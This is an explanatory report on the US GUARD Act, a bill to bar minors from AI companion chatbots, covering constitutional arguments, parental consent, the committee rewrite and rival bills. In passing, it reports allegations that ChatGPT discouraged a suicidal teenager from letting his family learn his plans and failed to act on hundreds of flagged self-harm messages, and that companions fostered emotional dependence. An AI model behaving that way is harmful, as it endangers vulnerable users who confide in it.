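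A more recent ruling favors supporters of age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, 6 to 3, a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny because states may already keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, and age checks are an ordinary way to do so. It held that adults "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification" for such material. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), intermediate scrutiny is less stringent than the test the Court applied in 2004 to a federal law on sexual content online.

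NetChoice reads *Paxton* narrowly and argues that the GUARD Act would block minors from speech that the Constitution fully protects. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, develops the argument in Techdirt's *Don’t Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*. Jung says the bill is content-based because its definition of a companion depends on subjects such as friendship and emotional interaction, so the government would have to explain why parental controls or strict safeguards would not be enough. Jung concedes that sexually explicit replies to minors are probably unprotected.

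That concession suggests the bill is safest where it resembles the Texas law, in requiring age checks to keep minors from sexually explicit chatbots. A ban on all companions would also cover conversations about friendship or loneliness, for which *Brown* is the closer precedent. The introduced version's findings call protecting children from chatbots that simulate human interaction "a compelling governmental interest", but a court would still ask for evidence and consider less restrictive measures. Britt's claim that companies can easily build safeguards would help the bill's opponents, because it implies that a less restrictive measure would work.

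These arguments assume that a chatbot's output is speech. Judge Anne Conway declined to decide that question in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, writing in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center reported. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, goes further than the judge did by reading the ruling as establishing that the output is unprotected because it lacks human intention.

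Free-speech lawyers criticised the ruling. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Eric Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only question is who is speaking. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he expected the company to press the point later in the case, but the settlement ended that opportunity. The ruling does not bind other courts. It concerned a claim for damages, so it did not address whether Congress can bar minors from using a chatbot.

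Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the bill would have a strong chance in court. He told Medill News Service that chatbot companies have "more of a diluted" speech interest than social media companies. This is plausible, since no one at Character.AI writes or selects each reply. But it does not refute NetChoice's argument, because users may have their own right to receive the replies, whoever or whatever produced them.

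Supporters could also argue that the bill regulates a product's design rather than the content of its speech. Judge Conway made a similar distinction when she let Garcia's product-liability claims proceed over alleged defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas it expressed. Goldman rejects the distinction, arguing that an app's design is part of its expression. The distinction would be hard to apply to companions because the bill identifies them largely by the kind of conversation they are designed to have.

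Under current precedent, NetChoice's objection to the ban is stronger than Thayer allows, but the outcome is uncertain. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* but not the reasoning, warned the Court against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally like an older one. Courts have more reason to heed that warning for a chatbot that remembers a child and says it loves them than they did for a video game.

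### Parental consent

EFF objects that a ban with no exception for parental consent replaces parents' guidance with a government rule. R Street and NetChoice argue that parents know their own children best. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) describes uses a parent might want to allow, such as practising social skills or getting patient help with schoolwork.

The sponsors' public statements do not explain why they left out consent. At the launch, Hawley described the bill as a simple rule that no companion "should be targeted at children", according to The Washington Times (2025). The bill's text goes further and would also keep minors out of companions aimed at adults. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, offered an explanation, telling Klein that the sponsors do not consider the technology safe "and they don't think the companies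 are going to fix it".

Some families' experience supports that view. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* quotes a mother who said she had "no idea" that a chatbot could do such psychological harm until her son changed. Her consent would have meant little if no one had told her the risks. But her experience is also a reason to inform parents better, and it does not explain why a parent who understands the risks should have no say.

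Congress had an alternative in the CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in September 2025. It would let minors use companions if a parent registered the account. This would answer the objection about parental choice but not the one about privacy, because companies would still have to find out which users were minors.

The GUARD Act's lack of a parental consent option could also weaken it in court. The two justices who would have upheld California's video game law both relied partly on the role of parents. Justice Stephen Breyer noted that a child could still get a game if a parent was willing to help, and Justice Clarence Thomas argued that there is no right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Both arguments are harder to apply to a law that overrides parents' consent.

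### What the companies did

The day after the senators introduced the bill, Character.AI announced that it would restrict minors' use of its service. From November 25, 2025, users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still create content with them. The company said it would use age-assurance technology to enforce the change, so its policy depended on some of the checks that the bill's critics oppose.

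The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which supports the bill, credits it with prompting the change. ITIF instead attributes the change to SB 243, a new California law on AI companions. The company was also facing several lawsuits, and the timing alone doesn't show how much each of these pressures contributed.

OpenAI's parental controls and age restrictions still let teenagers use ChatGPT. This approach is close to what R Street and ITIF recommend, since it leaves more of the decision to families. It also depends on parents using the controls and on the company identifying which users are minors. *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, the announcement of the committee's approval from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, responded to the case for voluntary action with a comparison to social media, which "we can't rely on" to regulate itself.

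Chamber of Progress, a policy group funded by the technology industry, opposed the bill from the start. "The answer is balance, not bans," its vice president K.J. Bagchi said in MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Would Ban Chatbot 'Companions' For Minors* (2025). Bagchi proposed transparency when children talk to AI, curbs on manipulative design, and reporting when sensitive issues arise. The bill's disclosure rules already provided a form of transparency. Curbs on manipulative design could address the emotional dependence that Garcia described without excluding every minor, but Bagchi did not specify in the statement what they would prohibit or who would enforce them.

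Another Chamber of Progress official, Aden Hizkias, told Medill News Service that a generation without access to these tools would lack the skills to use them. This objection is serious if the ban covers ChatGPT and similar assistants, but weak if it covers only simulated friends and romantic partners.

No AI company is known to have endorsed the introduced version. Its public supporters were mainly advocacy groups, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Rep. Foushee's office (2026) quoted another, Alliance for a Better Future, when House members introduced their own GUARD Act on April 30. Common Sense Media's representative had asked senators to ban AI companions for minors. The group praised the Senate bill in October 2025 but had not yet endorsed it.

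## The rewritten bill, the committee vote and the wait in Congress

The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the entire text of the GUARD Act before approving it on April 30, 2026. The new version requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions, which addresses the critics' broadest complaint. It keeps the ban on minors using them and raises the fines. Some news coverage of the vote still described the old text. K-12 Dive, for example, gave the maximum fine as $100,000 and wrote that all chatbot users would have to verify their age.

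The official file, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), prints the old text struck through and the new text after it. These are the main differences:

| | Introduced version | Reported version |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and proof of age | Every chatbot user | Every user of an AI companion |
| Accepted proof | Government ID or another commercially reasonable method | Verified ID; a bank, device or app-store account based on one; or another commercially reasonable method |
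| Sexual-content offence | Chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | Chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or erotically describes or simulates it to them |
| Suicide and violence offence | Encouraging, promoting or coercing; users of any age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing; minors only |
| Maximum criminal fine and civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
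| US Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas and broad rulemaking | No subpoena power; narrower rulemaking |
| State laws at least as protective | Stay in force | Stay in force |

### What now counts as a companion

The bill as introduced defined a companion by what its developer had designed it to do, while the new definition depends mostly on how the chatbot behaves. To count as a companion, a chatbot must interact in a way that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" and meet one of two other conditions. The first is that it persistently expresses affection for the user or engages with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

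Character.AI's bots still clearly meet the rewritten bill's definition of a companion. A clothing shop's returns bot is now much less likely to meet it, even if a customer can talk the bot into giving advice about a breakup. The shop would have to tell customers that the bot is an AI and does not provide professional services, but it would have to check ages only if the bot was a companion.

EFF credits Congress with narrowing the bill but finds the definition of a companion unclear in borderline cases, and still worries that it could cover sympathetic customer-service bots. That reading gives too little weight to the requirement that the bot simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, which one apology would hardly do. But the grammar leaves some doubt, because "sustained" may describe only the relationship and not the emotional interaction. The bill also doesn't define "social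 entity". A video-game character that runs on a language model and remembers the player could plausibly be a companion, although few people would think of it as one.

The new wording does not settle whether ChatGPT is a companion. Adam Raine's parents say he began using it for homework and came to confide in it over several months. If their account is right, ChatGPT engaged with his emotional disclosures, and OpenAI could no longer argue that it designed the product for other purposes. If that makes ChatGPT a companion, OpenAI would have to verify the age of all its users, and the bill would again affect teenagers who use ChatGPT for homework. The company might avoid this by making ChatGPT steer users away from emotional conversations, but that could turn away a teenager who has nobody else to tell.

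### The new age checks

An adult could now prove their age through a bank, a phone's operating system or an app store, as long as the age information there came from verified identification. The companion's provider would not need a copy of the ID. This partly answers NetChoice's warning about a "honeypot" of identity documents, because the age check would rely on records that other companies already hold.

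EFF objects that the methods still depend on a person's real-world identity. It adds that millions of Americans have no current government ID, no account at a major bank or no stable access to digital identity systems. EFF fairly describes the methods the bill names, but the bill also allows any other commercially reasonable method. The introduced version required such a method to work "reliably and accurately", while the new one requires only "reasonable certainty". An age estimate from a face scan, which does not require a name, is therefore more likely to qualify.

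The committee also dropped the clause that would have put every user through every check a provider offered, so companies could let people choose.

The data-security rules now cover both providers and the outside firms they hire to check ages. Providers may not use a firm based in, or closely affiliated with, China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. But the ban on sharing age data still has no stated exception for transfers between a provider and its contractor. Users wrongly classed as minors by an age check still have no right of appeal.

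The rewritten bill may have made the problem of repeated checks worse. The earlier version required providers to "review" verified accounts periodically, while the new one requires them to "re-verify" those accounts. Neither states an interval. The bill now also bars the Attorney General from imposing any requirement it does not expressly authorise, so a company could challenge a regulation that set an interval.

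### Narrower crimes and higher fines

The sexual-content offence now covers only making a chatbot publicly available, not designing or developing one, and prosecutors would have to show that the chatbot engages in the prohibited conduct. This addresses much of the Reason Foundation's objection, although the bill still has no safe harbor. The word "erotically" probably protects chatbots that answer factual questions about sex.

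The suicide offence has changed more and now protects only minors, although Matthew Raine and Britt had agreed at the September 2025 hearing that a 20-year-old should have protection too.

The committee also removed the words "encourages" and "promotes". Raine testified that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family discover his plans, which is easier to describe as encouraging suicide than as soliciting or inducing it. A chatbot that explained a method without urging the child to use it might also fall outside the new offence. Britt's August 2026 summary of the bill, which was about chatbots teaching such methods, does not reflect this change.

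The narrower wording should be easier to defend in court, because the First Amendment protects much speech that merely promotes something harmful. Two other changes may also be meant to help the law survive a legal challenge. The definition of a chatbot no longer refers to "new expressive content", a phrase that companies could have quoted when arguing that a chatbot's output is speech. A new severability clause would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part. The ban is the part most likely to be struck down, since it is still open to the objections that NetChoice and others raised against the first version.

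EFF argues that the higher penalties give small developers even more reason to block minors or remove conversational features when in doubt. Fewer developers need to worry under the narrower definition, but those unsure whether it covers them now risk larger penalties. EFF wrongly suggests, however, that state officials could impose the $250,000 penalties, which only the US Attorney General may seek.

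### The vote and the parents' letter

The committee approved the bill 22 to 0. Hawley said it had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" (Koch, 2026, *Hawley champions GUARD Act as heartbroken families say AI chatbots allegedly pushed*). He called the bill's approach "very modest" and said the sponsors "could've gone a lot broader" (Duball, *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*).

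Megan Garcia and Matthew and Maria Raine watched the vote with Mandi Furniss, whose teenager went into residential treatment after using chatbots. Before the markup, the four had sent the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees a letter that hundreds of others also signed, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots*. They contrasted the GUARD Act with proposals that offered only "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support" or left most of the work to parents and children.

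Axios took this as a reference to the CHATBOT Act, which Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had introduced with Brian Schatz two days before the vote. OpenAI supports that bill, which helps explain the parents' suspicion. But the bill would require a parent's consent before any teenager could have a ChatGPT account, while the GUARD Act might not restrict ChatGPT at all.

The attorneys general of 33 states also signed a letter urging Congress to pass the bill quickly, according to the National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026).

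Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the House companion, H.R. 8623, on the day of the vote. Foushee said that people under 18 "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots", but the summary in her office's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes a ban only on AI companions.

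### Parental consent and state laws

The rewritten bill did nothing for parents who want to decide for themselves. In June, ITIF objected in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* that a blanket ban ignores the differences between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, and even between two 16-year-olds. ITIF would give parents better controls and more information about children's conversations with companions.

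EFF gives the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. EFF says the obstacle would be an age check, but if the storyteller counts as a companion, the ban itself would stop the child from using it.

ITIF also complains that the "newly amended" bill would leave a patchwork of state laws in place, but the clause on state law was in the introduced version and the committee did not change it. The patchwork is real, as Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in state legislatures. A federal ban would leave states little to add on minors' access to companions, but companies would still face different state rules on other chatbots and on adult users. Whether that is a fault depends on how much one trusts Congress to keep a single national rule up to date, and its record on children's online safety is not encouraging.

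### The rival bills

The main alternatives in Congress would regulate how minors use chatbots instead of banning companions. Under the CHATBOT Act, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls. Teenagers would need verifiable parental consent, but a family account would be optional. For a teenager without one, the company would have to lock the teenager's account to its most protective settings, according to a summary from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

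This would give parents the choice that ITIF wants, but it would reduce teenagers' privacy. A family account would let parents read a full record of a teenager's conversations, and EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) warns that hackers and civil litigants would want those records too. A teenager who feared a parent's reaction might also stop confiding in the chatbot, which could be good or bad depending on whether they told a person instead.

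The CHATBOT Act does not require age verification. Nhando (2026), in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, points out that its protections apply only to users the company has identified as minors, so a child who lies about their age could largely avoid them. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, predicts that companies will check everyone's age anyway, because the bill also treats a company as knowing a user's age when the circumstances imply it, and a cautious company will not want to argue about that in court. If CCIA is right, the bill would create much the same privacy problem as the GUARD Act, and for a wider range of chatbots.

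Nhando also finds a gap in both bills. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet neither bill would require a company to end the conversation, alert a parent or call for help. The GUARD Act would punish a provider for soliciting a child's suicide through its chatbot, but not for failing to respond to a warning. The version of the CHATBOT Act that the Commerce Committee approved would go a little further. It would require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from "materially assisting suicide", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

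Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee approved four children's online safety bills on August 5. They included the CHATBOT Act and the Kids Online Safety Act. The other two were presumably the Youth AI Privacy Act and the SCREEN Act, which EFF lists as before the committee that day. The first would limit what AI companies do with minors' data, and the second would require age checks for sexually explicit material.

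Like the GUARD Act, these bills did not give industry the preemption of state law it wanted. Two days before the vote, CCIA complained that the Kids Online Safety Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act all set a federal minimum and let states add to it.

The House had already passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29. It combines more than a dozen bills, including safeguards for minors who use chatbots and age checks for pornography sites, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. The package would expand parental controls on social media, but it leaves out a provision that senators consider essential, the duty of care in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act. Several senators called the package "toothless". It is less clear whether it would override stricter state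 laws on chatbots.

Senators kept introducing alternatives over the summer. In June, John Curtis and Adam Schiff, who also sponsor the CHATBOT Act, proposed broader rules for chatbot providers. In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic conversations with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

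### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

The Judiciary Committee formally reported the GUARD Act on May 11, and it went onto the Senate calendar as No. 406. By then it had 19 cosponsors, 13 Democrats and six Republicans. A bill on the calendar is eligible for a vote, but in practice the majority leader, John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, decides whether to schedule one. Hawley called on Thune to hold a vote immediately after the markup and threatened to force one if necessary.

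Seven months later, there is no sign that he has. The Senate has apparently not voted on the bill, and no senator is known to have asked to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. The House does not appear to have acted on the companion bill either.

The GUARD Act could also pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes every year and to which members often attach unrelated measures. The Senate's proposed amendment to this year's bill includes another of Hawley's child-safety measures, the STOP CSAM Act, which he sponsors with Richard Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois. It would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Nobody is known to have tried to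 add the GUARD Act. Negotiators from the two chambers had not published their final text by December 5, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), and EFF expected a vote in the week of December 7.

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. The committee's unanimous vote would not carry over. A senator would have to reintroduce the GUARD Act under a new number, and it would normally go back to committee. Hawley and Britt will still be in the Senate to do that, but Durbin, also a cosponsor, is retiring. The same deadline applies to the CHATBOT Act and the House package.
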